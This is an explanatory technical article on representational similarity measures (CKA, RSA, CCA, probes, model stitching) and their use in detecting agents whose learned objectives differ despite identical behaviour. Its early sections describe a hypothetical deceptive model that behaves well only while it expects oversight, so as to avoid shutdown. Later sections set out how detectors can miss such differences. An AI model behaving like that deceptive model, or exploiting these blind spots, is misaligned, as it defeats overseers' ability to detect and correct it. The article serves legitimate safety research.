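# Comparing the internal representations of trained agents to detect different learned objectives

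## Why agents that behave alike can have different objectives, and how representations are compared

A trained neural network passes an input through a series of layers to produce an output, and each layer computes a list of numbers called activations. Researchers compare the activations of two networks on the same inputs to measure how similarly the networks process them. Neuroscientists use such comparisons to relate brains to one another and to computational models, and machine-learning researchers use them to study how architecture, training data and chance affect what a network learns. The comparisons may also be useful in AI safety, because two agents can behave alike on every test and still pursue different objectives once conditions change. Comparing their activations might reveal the difference beforehand, and might also help detect when a single agent's objective shifts during further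 training.

### Rewards and learned objectives

An agent is a system that repeatedly observes its surroundings and acts on them. Its policy is the rule that maps each observation to an action, and in most current agents a neural network implements it. In reinforcement learning, the designers write a reward function that assigns a number to each step the agent takes. A training algorithm then adjusts the network's weights so that the policy collects more reward, which it does by minimising a training loss computed from the agent's experience. The reward and the loss shape the weights, but the finished network need not contain either of them.

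The learned objective is what the finished agent competently pursues. It can be identified from the agent's choices in situations where the candidate goals require different actions. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) write R for the reward the designers train on and R′ for the reward the agent appears to optimise in a new environment. If R′ differs from R but correlated with it throughout training, R′ is a proxy goal. In one of their games, the coin was always at the far end of the level during training, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end" brought the same reward. Langosco and colleagues expect training to favour a proxy when it is easier to learn than the real goal, for instance because it relies on simpler features or yields reward more often.

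The word "competently" matters in this definition because an agent that gets stuck or flails in a new environment has lost a capability, and its behaviour is not evidence of another goal. Langosco and colleagues formalise this distinction by asking whether the agent's path through the environment is more probable if it was produced by some reward-maximiser or by some policy with no particular goal. They speak of goal misgeneralisation only in the first case. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists goal misgeneralisation as one of two ways in which models become misaligned. The other is goal misspecification, where the goal that the developers supply is itself a poor stand-in for what they want.

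### Two models with the same record

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, explain why good behaviour in training does not determine which objective an agent has learned. They treat training as a search through possible settings of a network's weights, guided by a score that depends only on the network's outputs on the training data. Two settings can both score well on those data but give different outputs on other inputs. The score then favours neither, so which one training produces depends on the biases of the architecture and the algorithm, and on chance factors such as the random initial weights.

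They illustrate the extreme case with two imagined AI systems, both very knowledgeable and intelligent. The intended model, A1, performs its task as the designers meant. The deceptive model, A2, pursues some undesired goal but knows that its overseers may shut it down if it acts badly, which would defeat that goal, so it acts well as long as it expects oversight. A1 and A2 behave identically in training even if the designers' score is flawless, so the designers cannot tell from the training record which one they have. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives a more general result. It calls an environment ambiguous between two goals when behaviour in training cannot distinguish them, and shows that training in such an environment may yield an agent that optimises the wrong goal elsewhere.

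These arguments show only what is possible. Shah and colleagues say that their framework does not predict which model training will produce, and that they designed many of their examples to show the failure, so the examples reveal little about how common the failure is. The arguments also assume that A1 and A2 behave exactly alike, whereas real agents usually differ a little even on the inputs they trained on.

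One reason to look inside agents is that the score depends only on their outputs. Shah and colleagues suggest that interpretability, the study of a network's internal computation, could help select models that produce good outputs for good reasons. They think it is most useful where the computation encodes the knowledge that an action is not what the designers intended. A2 has to use such knowledge even on ordinary inputs to keep behaving well, and A1 does not, so their activations could differ while their actions match.

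However, A1 is by assumption as knowledgeable as A2, so it may also represent the fact that bad behaviour would lead to a shutdown. A method that only detects whether this fact is represented would then find it in both agents, even though they use it differently. Shah and colleagues add that using interpretability tools to select models might produce a model that deceives the tools too. Their definition of a goal also refers only to behaviour and does not require the network to represent the goal, so an agent can have a learned objective in their sense even if no single unit or direction in its activations represents it.

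### What a comparison would have to establish

Three questions are easy to confuse: whether two agents' representations differ, whether the difference concerns the objective, and which objective each agent has. Most similarity measures address only the first question, and the answer is nearly always yes, because two networks that start from different random weights end with different activations even if the rest of their training is identical.

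Inferring an agent's objective from its activations requires some link between activations and outputs. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023), a survey of more than fifty measures, distinguishes representational similarity, which concerns the activations of intermediate layers, from functional similarity, which concerns outputs. If two networks give different outputs on some inputs, their representations of those inputs must differ at some layer, unless the final layer accounts for the whole difference. However, networks with the same outputs may also have quite different representations.

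A1 and A2 produce the same outputs on training inputs, so their representations need not differ there, and any difference need not come from their objectives. On separating inputs, where the two objectives call for different actions, the agents must differ internally, but an observer can already tell them apart by watching what they do. Comparing representations is therefore most valuable where separating inputs are hard to build or the agent can recognise them as tests. A2 is such a case, because a separating input for it is a situation in which it believes that nobody is watching.

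Identifying the objective is even harder. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) contrasts language models with animals, whose basic drives biologists can guess with some confidence. A language model's beliefs and goals are both uncertain, and many combinations of them predict the same behaviour. There may be no correct answer about which combination the model has. In their formal treatment, Langosco and colleagues likewise infer a probability distribution over rewards from an agent's behaviour, and several rewards may remain plausible.

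### Four measures of representational similarity

The measures all start from matrices of activations. A researcher feeds n inputs to a network and records the activations of one layer in a matrix X, with one row per input and one column per neuron. The same inputs produce a matrix Y in the other network, possibly with a different number of columns. Researchers usually subtract each column's mean, and the formulas below assume this.

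The neurons of a layer have no meaningful order, so subtracting Y from X entry by entry would make little sense. A researcher has to decide which differences between the matrices to ignore. A measure is invariant to a transformation if applying the transformation to X or to Y leaves the score unchanged, and most of the disagreement over which measure to use is about which invariances are right.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which Kriegeskorte and colleagues introduced in neuroscience in 2008, compares networks without matching their neurons. For each network, the researcher computes how similar the activations are for every pair of inputs. With n inputs, this gives a list of n(n−1)/2 numbers per network, and the score is the correlation between the two lists. It is high when the same pairs of inputs produce similar activations in both networks. The original version uses Pearson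 correlation to compare the inputs within a network and Spearman's rank correlation to compare the lists, but other choices change what the score ignores. For example, rotating the activations can change the score when inputs are compared with Pearson correlation, but not when they are compared with Euclidean distance.

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds a weighted sum of the neurons in X and a weighted sum of the neurons in Y that correlate as strongly as possible across the inputs. It then finds more such pairs, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones, until no dimensions are left. The score is the mean of these correlations or of their squares. Because the weights can take any values, applying an invertible linear map to the activations, such as a stretch, shear or rotation, does not change the score.

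Linear centered kernel alignment (linear CKA) also compares patterns of similarity between inputs, with the dot product as the measure of similarity. Let ‖M‖ stand for the Frobenius norm of a matrix M, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, and let ᵀ stand for the transpose. Then

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖).

The matrix XXᵀ contains the dot product of every pair of inputs as represented in one network, and YYᵀ contains the same for the other. Multiplying these two matrices entry by entry and summing the products gives ‖YᵀX‖², so the numerator measures how well the two sets of dot products agree. The denominator scales the result to lie between 0 and 1. Rotations, reflections and uniform changes of scale do not affect linear CKA, but stretching one direction relative to another does.

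Procrustes distance takes a more literal approach. It rotates (and if need be reflects) X until it lies as close to Y as possible and reports what is left over. For matrices with equal numbers of columns this is the minimum of ‖XQ − Y‖ over all orthogonal matrices Q, and it equals

√(‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2‖XᵀY‖∗),

where ‖M‖∗ is the sum of the singular values of M. Being a distance, it is 0 for representations that a rotation can bring together, and it grows as they diverge. It takes scale into account unless the researcher first rescales both matrices to norm 1.

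| Measure | Ignores rotation? | Ignores uniform scaling? | Ignores any invertible linear map? |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA | Depends on how it compares inputs | Yes, in the original version | No |
| CCA | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Linear CKA | Yes | Yes | No |
| Procrustes distance | Yes | Only after rescaling to norm 1 | No |

### Why linear CKA displaced canonical correlation

There is a reasonable argument that a measure of similarity between representations should ignore every invertible linear map. Suppose a fully connected layer takes a representation X as input. If we multiply X by an invertible matrix A and the layer's weights by the inverse of A, the layer's outputs don't change, and the network seems to work as before. Raghu and colleagues made a similar argument in 2017.

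Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) rejected the argument in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, which introduced CKA for comparing neural networks. They proved that a measure with this invariance is useless when a layer has at least as many neurons as there are inputs, as layers in convolutional networks often do. If X and Y both have n linearly independent rows, some invertible matrix turns X into Y, so the measure must give both the same score against any third representation, whatever the networks have learned.

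They also objected that gradient descent, the usual training procedure, is itself sensitive to linear maps. This objection holds regardless of the number of inputs. In the simplest case, gradient descent learns fastest along the directions in which its inputs vary most, so the size of a direction affects what the next layer learns. Networks that start from different random weights also develop similar large directions, and the distances between inputs, which depend mostly on those directions, are similar across networks. An invariant measure discards this information, so it cannot distinguish two networks that match only in their large directions from two that match only in their small ones.

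Kornblith and colleagues then proposed a sanity check. If two networks have the same design and are trained on the same data from different random weights, each layer of one should be most similar to the layer at the same depth in the other. They tested this on ten convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. Linear CKA matched the right layers 99.3% of the time, compared with 1.4% for CCA using the mean correlation and 10.6% using the mean squared correlation. The gap was much smaller for Transformers, the architecture behind current language models. Every measure did reasonably well on them, and CCA with squared correlations was among the slightly better ones.

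A measure does well on this check if it finds what networks have in common despite different starting weights. To detect different objectives, it should also respond to differences in goals. CKA reduces the effects of chance by giving most of the weight to directions with large variance, so it could well miss a goal represented in a direction with small variance. Researchers have also changed the CKA scores of image classifiers without changing their outputs, so a low score may not indicate different objectives.

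### Baselines and probes

Interpreting a CKA of 0.9 between two agents requires knowing what score to expect if their objectives were the same. Researchers can estimate this with a seed baseline. They train several agents identically except for the random seed, which fixes the initial weights and the order of the training data, and measure how much the agents' representations differ. If two other agents may have different objectives, a difference between their representations is evidence of this only if it exceeds the differences within the baseline group. The baseline has to use the same architecture and layer, because Kornblith and colleagues found that representations become more similar as networks get wider, and that this happens at smaller widths in early layers than in late ones.

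Part of the similarity between two representations can be an artefact of how it is measured. According to *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), the CKA of two unrelated representations rises roughly with the ratio of neurons to inputs, and RSA, CCA and Procrustes scores are inflated in a similar way. The paper calibrates each score against a null distribution of scores for unrelated data. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) shows that a debiased version of CKA has an expected score of zero when the inputs of the two networks are randomly paired. This correction sets the low end of the scale, and a suspicious agent would have to score below the seed baseline, which is near the high end.

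Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024) use a seed baseline in *ReSi*, a benchmark of 24 similarity measures, and one of their tests is close to the problem of hidden objectives. They planted shortcut features in the training data of classifiers. In one group of five networks the shortcut always matched the right label, in another it was random, and in further groups it was right for a fixed share of the examples. They then compared representations on test inputs with randomised shortcuts, so that networks relying on the shortcut would give different answers from networks relying on the real content. A measure does well if it rates networks from the same group as more alike than networks from different groups, and a score of 1 means perfect separation. Linear CKA scored 1.00 for a ResNet image classifier. For BERT, a language model, it scored 0.38 on sentences from film reviews, and no measure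 exceeded 0.64. With the right inputs and a proper baseline, a comparison can therefore distinguish networks that rely on different features, but success with one kind of network doesn't reliably predict success with another. A classifier's reliance on a feature is also simpler than an agent's objective.

These scores don't show what information differs between agents. To find out, researchers train a probe, a simple classifier or regression that predicts a given quantity from an agent's activations. If a probe can recover a coin's position from one agent's activations but not from the other's, researchers at least know that the difference involves the coin's position. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) probes agents in a navigation task for their plans and their internal picture of the environment, so it can judge their actions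 against what they believe as well as against the facts.

Researchers can only probe for quantities they have already thought of, and a successful probe shows that the information is present, but the policy may never use it. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a stricter standard from neuroscience, under which a pattern of activity represents something only if that thing can be reliably decoded from the pattern and intervening on the pattern changes behaviour in the expected way. The paper also points out that a failed probe proves little in the worst case. Homomorphic encryption allows computation on encrypted data without decrypting them, so a system could in principle use information that no simple probe can read, although such computation is generally too slow for practical use.

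### An illustration: the coin and the exit

The agents in this example are invented, and the numbers are calculated rather than measured in an experiment. In every state, a coin and an exit are each to the left or right of the agent. Agent A walks towards the coin and agent B towards the exit. The layer being compared has one unit in each agent. A's unit is +1 when the coin is on the right and −1 when it is on the left, and B's unit encodes the side of the exit in the same way. Each object is on the right in half of the states, so both units have mean zero.

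Let p be the fraction of states in which the coin and the exit are on opposite sides. With n states, XᵀX and YᵀY both equal n. The product of the two units is +1 when the coin and the exit are on the same side and −1 when they are on opposite sides, so YᵀX equals (1 − p)n − pn, or (1 − 2p)n. Linear CKA is therefore (1 − 2p)².

If the coin is always on the same side as the exit, as it might be throughout training, p is 0 and CKA is 1. The agents have different objectives, but no measure could find a difference in this layer because the two matrices are identical. CKA falls to 0.81 with 5% separating inputs and to 0 with 50%, then rises again above 50%. If the objects are always on opposite sides, the agents act differently in every state, yet CKA is 1 because Y is X with its sign reversed and CKA ignores reflections.

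Suppose that both agents also have a unit for a feature of the maze layout, which is uncorrelated with either object and takes the values +3 and −3. Its amplitude is three times that of the unit for the coin or the exit, so its variance is nine times as large. CKA depends on the squares of the variances, so the shared feature has a weight of 81 against 1, and the score becomes (81 + (1 − 2p)²)/82. At p = 0.5, the score rises from 0 to 81/82, or about 0.99, even though the agents still choose opposite directions in half of the states.

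| Fraction p of states with coin and exit on opposite sides | CKA without the layout feature | CKA with it | Mean squared canonical correlation with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 0.81 | 0.998 | 0.905 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.988 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Ordinary inputs can thus hide a difference in objectives completely, and shared features can nearly hide it even on separating inputs. In the last column, CCA drops to 0.5 because it gives the layout and the goal equal weight. But it also gives that weight to everything else, including noise. If each agent has 98 additional units of faint, independent noise, then at p = 0.5, as the number of states becomes very large, the CCA score approaches 0.01 for A and B and 0.02 for two agents that both have the coin as their objective. Irrelevant differences then almost hide the difference in objectives. With fewer states, chance correlations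 raise both scores, and with no more states than units, both are about 1 whatever the agents' objectives.

A probe does better here because it can single out one small feature. At p = 0.5, a probe for the side of the coin succeeds on agent A and does no better than chance on agent B, however large the layout feature is. At p = 0, it succeeds on both, because the exit's position reveals the coin's. It would also succeed on both at p = 0.5 if B had a unit for the coin that its policy ignored. To check whether an agent's policy uses such a unit, one would have to flip the unit and see whether the agent turns around.

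Real networks show amplitude ratios similar to the one assumed here for the shared feature. Lampinen and colleagues describe a small network that learned to classify its inputs by two independent features, one easy (a linear function of the input) and one hard (a highly nonlinear function). Although the network learned both well, the easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variance in its last hidden layer and the hard one for only about 5%. The underlying experiments, in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), show that features can also account for more of the variance when they are more common in the data or when the network learns them earlier. It is not yet known whether the features that determine an agent's goal tend to be among those that account for little variance, and the answer may vary from agent to agent.

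Such imbalances distort comparisons much as the layout feature does. Under RSA, the network that computed both features looked very similar to networks that computed only the easy one, and very different from networks that computed only the hard one. Imbalances can also make the seed baseline misleading. Networks can compute the same nonlinear feature in ways that no linear map relates, so networks that had learned the same hard tasks did not look much alike. They resembled a network trained on easy tasks more than they resembled each other, although that network could not do the hard tasks at all. A detector that flagged networks only when similarity fell below the seed baseline would have missed it.

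## Linear networks that compute the same function from different representations

Trained networks differ in many ways at once, so it is often hard to say why two of them have dissimilar representations. Linear networks are simple enough to analyze exactly, so they can be used to test whether a network's function and its representations constrain each other. In general they constrain each other only weakly, although some pressures during training can strengthen this constraint.

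### Rescaling one hidden unit

A network with one hidden layer and no nonlinearity turns an input x into hidden activations h = W₁x and then into outputs y = W₂h, so y = W₂W₁x. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ leaves every output unchanged because Q⁻¹ and Q cancel, as in the argument for ignoring invertible linear maps. But the replacement changes the hidden activations from h to Qh.

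Even a very simple Q can have a large effect on linear CKA. Suppose that the hidden layer has 100 units with uncorrelated activations of equal variance. Multiply the incoming weights of one unit by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10. Q is then a diagonal matrix with one entry of 10 and 99 entries of 1. If X holds the old activations on n inputs, scaled to variance 1, the new activations are Y = XQ, and

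- YᵀX = nQ, with squared norm n²(100 + 99) = 199n²
- XᵀX = nI, with norm 10n
- YᵀY = nQ², with norm n√(100² + 99) = n√10099.

Linear CKA is therefore 199/(10√10099), or about 0.20. A factor of 2 in place of 10 would give 0.96, and a factor of 3 would give 0.80. The two networks give the same outputs even on separating inputs, so treating the score of 0.20 as a sign of different objectives would be a false positive. The example also works for networks with rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged, because multiplying a ReLU's input by a positive factor multiplies its output by the same factor.

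Misses are just as easy to construct. If two networks share W₁ but have different readout weights W₂, their hidden layers are identical and every similarity measure gives them a perfect score, even though their outputs could be opposite on every input.

### Four families of solutions

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out how far this freedom extends in two-layer linear networks that minimise the mean squared error on a training set. The hidden layer is at least as wide as the narrower of the input and output. Such networks have no suboptimal local minima, and many different pairs of W₁ and W₂ reach the lowest possible error.

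To describe all of these pairs, they divided the input directions into three groups. Relevant directions vary in the training data and help predict the targets, irrelevant ones vary but do not help, and unobserved ones never vary in training. The hidden layer must represent the relevant directions and may also represent irrelevant ones, as long as the readout cancels them.

Braun and colleagues then defined four families of solutions. In the table, H is the matrix of hidden activations on the training inputs.

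| Family | What it minimises besides the training error | Do the training data determine the hidden similarities? |
|---|---|---|
| General linear solutions | Nothing | No |
| Least-squares solutions | ‖W₂W₁‖² | No |
| Minimum representation-norm solutions | ‖H‖² + ‖W₂‖² | Yes |
| Minimum weight-norm solutions | ‖W₁‖² + ‖W₂‖² | Yes |

The last column concerns the matrix of dot products between the hidden activations of every pair of inputs, which RSA and linear CKA compare. In the first two families, this matrix varies between solutions. In the other two, the solutions' hidden layers differ only by rotations and reflections, which leave the dot products unchanged. Braun and colleagues call the representations in the first two families task-agnostic and those in the other two task-specific.

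To illustrate the difference, they used a task in which a network has to place 16 items, such as a pea, in a hierarchy of categories (alive, a plant, a vegetable and so on). They found a general linear solution that performs the task perfectly although its hidden activations, plotted as a grid, form a picture of an elephant. The similarities between items' representations in this solution are unrelated to the hierarchy. In minimum representation-norm solutions, items have more similar representations the closer they are in the hierarchy.

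### Which pressures constrain the representation

Braun and colleagues tested three properties that training might favour and that might rule out the arbitrary solutions. Requiring good generalisation does not rule them out, because the error on new data depends only on the product W₂W₁, and many hidden layers are compatible with the best product. Requiring robustness to input noise fails for the same reason. Noise with variance σ² adds (σ²/2)‖W₂W₁‖² to the expected loss, which is smallest for the least-squares solutions, and these still allow nearly arbitrary representations.

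Noise in the weights has a different effect. If Ξ₁ and Ξ₂ are small random errors in the two weight matrices, the output becomes (W₂ + Ξ₂)(W₁ + Ξ₁)x. The expansion includes Ξ₂W₁x, which grows with the hidden activations, and W₂Ξ₁x, which grows with the readout weights. With suitably scaled noise and P training inputs, the expected loss is (‖H‖² + ‖W₂‖²)/2P plus a constant, and only the minimum representation-norm solutions minimise it. In the rescaling example, suppose the unit's activations and outgoing weights each contributed 1 to ‖H‖² + ‖W₂‖² before the rescaling. Afterwards they contribute 100 and 0.01, so the unit's total contribution is about 50 times as large.

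Robustness to weight noise therefore makes representations comparable, but it does not reveal hidden objectives. Braun and colleagues' formula for the hidden-layer similarities in this family implies that they are the matrix square root of the similarities between the network's outputs on the training inputs. Two such networks with the same training outputs must have a CKA of 1 on those inputs, even if they behave differently on other inputs.

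A linear version of the coin and the exit shows how this happens. Let c and e be the positions of the coin and the exit, and suppose that c = e throughout training. A network with output ac + (1 − a)e fits the training data for any value of a. It follows the coin when a = 1 and the exit when a = 0. Weight noise does not favour any value of a, because the hidden activations on training inputs are the same for all of them. Input noise favours a = ½, which minimises a² + (1 − a)², so it selects a network that follows the midpoint between the two objects. In this model, robustness to input noise therefore determines which function the network computes, but not how the network represents it. Robustness to weight noise determines the representation on training inputs, but the network's output can still vary when c and e differ.

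### Simulated comparisons and nonlinear networks

Braun and colleagues also simulated comparisons between such networks. They moved networks at random among the solutions to a small regression task and compared the hidden layers along the way. How well one hidden layer could linearly predict another depended mainly on which families the two solutions came from, and only slightly on whether the networks computed the same function. RSA scores fluctuated unpredictably whenever a task-agnostic solution was involved. Even two task-specific solutions to the same task did not match perfectly if one minimised the representation norm and the other the weight norm.

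In another simulation, the researchers fitted a linear decoder to a network's hidden layer at the start of the walk and kept using it as the weights drifted. The decoder soon failed, although the network still solved the task as well as before. A probe's failure during fine-tuning is therefore not sufficient evidence that the model's objective has changed.

The exact theory does not cover nonlinear networks, but they can also compute the same function from different representations. Braun and colleagues trained a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden units to classify handwritten digits. They then altered its weights until the hidden activations for 1,024 training images formed a picture of two elephants, without changing its predicted labels on the training set. They also changed networks in ways that preserve the outputs exactly on the data, such as rescaling units, duplicating them, or adding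 units with no outgoing weights. Without noise, none of these changes affected test accuracy. With noise in the weights, the rescaled and enlarged networks deteriorated faster than the originals, as the linear theory would suggest.

These results show which representations are possible, regardless of how a network found its solution, but they are little guide to which ones training usually produces. Gradient descent from small initial weights tends to find solutions with small norms, which would favour task-specific representations. This may partly explain why Kornblith and colleagues could match the layers of independently trained networks so reliably. Contrived representations such as the elephant are unlikely to appear by accident, but smaller departures from the minimum-norm solutions may well be common.

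### When similar representations imply similar function

Almudévar and Ortega (2026) prove in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* that representational similarity guarantees functional similarity, though not the reverse. Their conclusion seems to contradict Braun and colleagues.

The two papers define these terms differently. Let Z₁ and Z₂ be the representations in two networks, and let T be a task, meaning any quantity the input determines, such as the correct label. Almudévar and Ortega write I(Z₂; T | Z₁) for the information about T that Z₂ adds once Z₁ is known. They call the representations functionally similar for T if I(Z₂; T | Z₁) and I(Z₁; T | Z₂) are both zero. Representational similarity is the same condition with the input in place of T. Since the input determines T, two representations with the same information about the input must have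 the same information about T.

Functional similarity in this sense is about what an ideal readout could extract from a layer, while Braun and colleagues study what the network's actual readout does. The following cases show how both results can be true.

| Pair of networks | Same outputs? | Same hidden similarities? | Same information about the input? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden unit rescaled | Yes | No | Yes |
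| Same hidden layer, different readouts | No | Yes | Yes |
| One hidden layer also carries an irrelevant feature | Yes | No | No |

The second row matters most for objectives. Suppose two agents have identical hidden layers that encode the positions of both the coin and the exit, but one agent's readout uses the coin and the other's uses the exit. The layers are functionally similar for both tasks by Almudévar and Ortega's definition, because either layer could support either policy. Their theorem guarantees that the agents could pursue the same objective with suitable readouts, but it does not establish whether they do.

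Information in this sense may be impossible to extract in practice, so the paper also defines versions limited to a chosen family of maps. The best map in the family recovers some share of each representation's variance from the other, and the similarity score is the lower of the two shares. For the rescaled network above, the score is 1 if the family includes all linear maps, but only about 0.60 if it includes just rotations and uniform scaling. Whether the two networks count as similar therefore depends on which maps the researcher allows.

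The experiments covered 58 image classifiers and 12,459 pairs of layers. In fully connected networks, CKA (R² = 0.937) and RSA (R² = 0.912) both closely tracked the score for rotations and uniform scaling. When representational similarity was close to 1, one network could almost always use the other's activations with little loss of accuracy, but this was often possible when similarity was low too. Almudévar and Ortega did not test Transformers or agents.

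### Model stitching

To measure functional similarity, Almudévar and Ortega used model stitching, which Lenc and Vedaldi introduced for image classifiers. A researcher connects the early layers of network A to the late layers of network B with a stitching layer, which is a simple and usually affine map, and trains only that layer. If the combined network performs about as well as B, then A's activations contain the information that B's late layers use, in a form that a simple map can convert.

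Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021), in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, stitched together pairs of convolutional networks, A and B, that differed only in their random initial weights. They compared two ways of fitting the stitching layer. Direct matching makes A's activations as close as possible to B's, while task-loss matching trains the combined network to reproduce B's outputs. Task-loss matching almost fully preserved accuracy at most layers of a ResNet-20, and even the worst layer retained 80% of it. Direct matching sometimes failed badly. As task-loss training improved the combined network, the CKA between the translated activations and B's own tended to fall, so geometric closeness was a poor guide to how well the combined network performed. Closeness and performance are still related in theory, since *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation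 Alignment* (2025) uses the alignment of two representations to bound the error of a stitched model.

Stitching can reveal differences that CKA obscures. In the earlier example with the large maze-layout feature, CKA was 0.99 even when the coin and the exit were on opposite sides in half of the states. If we stitch the coin-seeking agent's layer into the exit-seeking agent and train the result to act like the exit-seeker, it chooses the right direction only half the time, because the coin-seeker's layer contains no information about the exit. Stitching in the reverse direction also fails, because the exit-seeker's layer contains no information about the coin. But when one layer contains all the information in the other and more, stitching works in only one direction, which is why Almudévar and Ortega insist on testing both.

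The method is much less informative on inputs where the two objectives agree. Smith and colleagues had found that networks relying on different cues can be stitched successfully, and Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026) followed this up in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*. They trained one classifier on ordinary photographs and another on photographs with an added coloured pixel that indicated the class. The second classifier did little better than chance without the pixel. Yet its deep-layer activations worked well in the first classifier when the test images contained both the pixel and the usual content. Both networks had grouped the images by class, so the stitching layer only had to match the groups. In other tests, the stitching layer learned to use pixel cues that neither network had been trained on.

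To fix this, Athanasiadis and colleagues train the stitching layer on synthetic images. For each training image, they start from random noise and adjust it until the front network's representation of it almost exactly matches that of the original. The stitched network must reproduce the other network's response to the synthetic image. If the front network relies only on the pixel, the synthetic image need not contain any recognisable object, and the other network will respond to it quite differently than to the original. The procedure in effect generates separating inputs without requiring a guess at the cue. Measured this way, the similarity between the pixel-based classifier and the ordinary one fell to chance at deeper layers. Similarity also fell somewhat for networks that differed only in their random seed, so a seed baseline is still necessary. They tested only image classifiers, and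 it is unclear whether synthetic inputs would be as useful for agents that act over many steps.

Stitching can also succeed by using information that the first network ignores. If the coin-seeker had a unit for the exit that did not affect its decisions, the stitching layer could pass that unit's value to the exit-seeker, and the agents would look alike.

### Model Alignment Search

*Model Alignment Search* (Satchel Grant, 2025) addresses this weakness by intervening on both networks. It builds on *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), which searches for a subspace of one network's activations that plays the role of a variable in a proposed algorithm. The 2023 method tests a subspace by copying its values from a run on one input into a run on another and checking whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts.

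Model Alignment Search learns a scaled rotation Q for each network, so that the first few rotated dimensions hold whatever drives behaviour. Let D be the matrix that keeps those dimensions and sets the rest to zero. To transfer information from network j to network i, which here have layers of equal width, the method replaces the activation hᵢ with

Qᵢ⁻¹((I − D)Qᵢhᵢ + DQⱼhⱼ),

and lets network i continue from there. Training adjusts the rotations so that network i then behaves as network j would have done. The method also makes such swaps between different inputs to the same network, which discourages it from relying on activity that does not affect behaviour. The final score is the accuracy in the worst direction of transfer.

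Grant tested this on small networks that read some symbols and then had to produce the same number of responses. In GRUs, a type of recurrent network, transfers needed about four dimensions to work well, whereas stitching was nearly perfect with a map of rank 2. A stitching layer replaces the whole activation vector, so it only has to produce one adequate vector for each behaviour.

The method also disagreed with the correlational measures in both directions. RSA gave a low score to the input embeddings of GRUs that differed only in their seed, although the contents were interchangeable. The low score was partly an artefact of rank correlation, and it rose to near its maximum with Pearson correlation. Between GRUs and Transformers, CKA and RSA suggested considerable similarity in the hidden states, but transfers mostly failed. A GRU keeps a running count in its hidden state, while these Transformers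 recompute the count at every step, so changing one hidden state affects the two differently. The networks all performed the same task with nearly perfect accuracy, so the method had found a difference in mechanism without any difference in objective.

Grant's method could also miss a difference in objective. Suppose the coin-seeker and the exit-seeker each have a unit that determines which way they walk. If we copy the activation of the coin-seeker's unit into the exit-seeker's, the exit-seeker walks where the coin-seeker would have gone. The transfer succeeds in every state, including those where the coin and the exit are on opposite sides, because the training target is the behaviour of the network that supplies the activations. The stitching test above failed on the same agents because its target was the receiving network's behaviour. Grant's method can also transfer a specific variable,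 such as a number, and a researcher could use this to test whether the coin's position affects both agents, but they would need to know beforehand that the coin might matter.

In the experiment closest to detecting misaligned models, Grant fine-tuned copies of a small language model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, on either toxic or non-toxic text, with three seeds for each. Transfers worked better between two toxic models than between a toxic and a non-toxic one. However, two non-toxic models did not match each other significantly better than they matched toxic ones. A developer with only non-toxic models for comparison could not have used this score to identify a toxic model, even though the difference was already plain from the models' text.

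## Image classifiers whose CKA scores changed while their outputs did not

Rescaling a hidden unit changes linear CKA by altering how a layer represents every input. Moving the activations of only some inputs, sometimes just one, can lower the score just as much. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) proved this in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* and manipulated the CKA scores of trained image classifiers with little effect on their accuracy. Other researchers had already noticed that outliers and high-variance directions can dominate CKA. The theorem explained why, and later critiques of CKA and proposed fixes often start from it.

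### The subset-translation theorem

Let x be the vector of a layer's activations for one input, and suppose that the n vectors have mean zero. Choose a subset S that contains a fraction ρ of the inputs. Leave the activations for S where they are, and move those for all other inputs a distance c along a unit vector v. As c grows, the linear CKA between the original and the altered activations approaches

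ρ/(1 − ρ) · ‖m‖²/E‖x‖² · √D.

Here m is the mean of x over S, and E‖x‖² is the mean squared length of x over all inputs. D is the participation ratio, an estimate of how many dimensions the activations effectively occupy. It is defined as D = (Σλᵢ)²/Σλᵢ², where λᵢ is the variance along the i-th principal axis. If k axes share all the variance equally, D equals k.

The proof uses the fact that, for large c, the gap between the two groups is much larger than all other differences in the altered activations. After centring, these activations are therefore close to c·uvᵀ, where u is a column with the entry −(1 − ρ) for each input in S and ρ for each of the others. When c·uvᵀ is substituted for Y in the CKA formula, c cancels and the result is ‖Xᵀu‖²/(‖XᵀX‖ · ‖u‖²). The limit then follows from ‖Xᵀu‖² = n²ρ²‖m‖², ‖u‖² = nρ(1 − ρ) and ‖XᵀX‖ = nE‖x‖²/√D.

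The altered activations therefore encode little except which group an input belongs to, and the limit measures how much this grouping already shaped the original activations. If the original activations form two tight clusters of equal size, moving the clusters further apart leaves CKA at 1, but the score falls if the grouping was a minor feature.

Davari and colleagues illustrated this with artificial data. They drew 10,000 points from a 1,000-dimensional unit cube and 10,000 more from an identical cube whose centre was 1.1 away along the first axis. They then moved the second cloud in a random direction. ρ is ½, so the first factor is 1. The first cloud's mean is 0.55 from the overall mean, so ‖m‖² is about 0.30. Each of the 1,000 coordinates has a variance of 1/12 within a cloud, so E‖x‖² is about 83.6. With D at about 987, these values give a limit of about 0.11.

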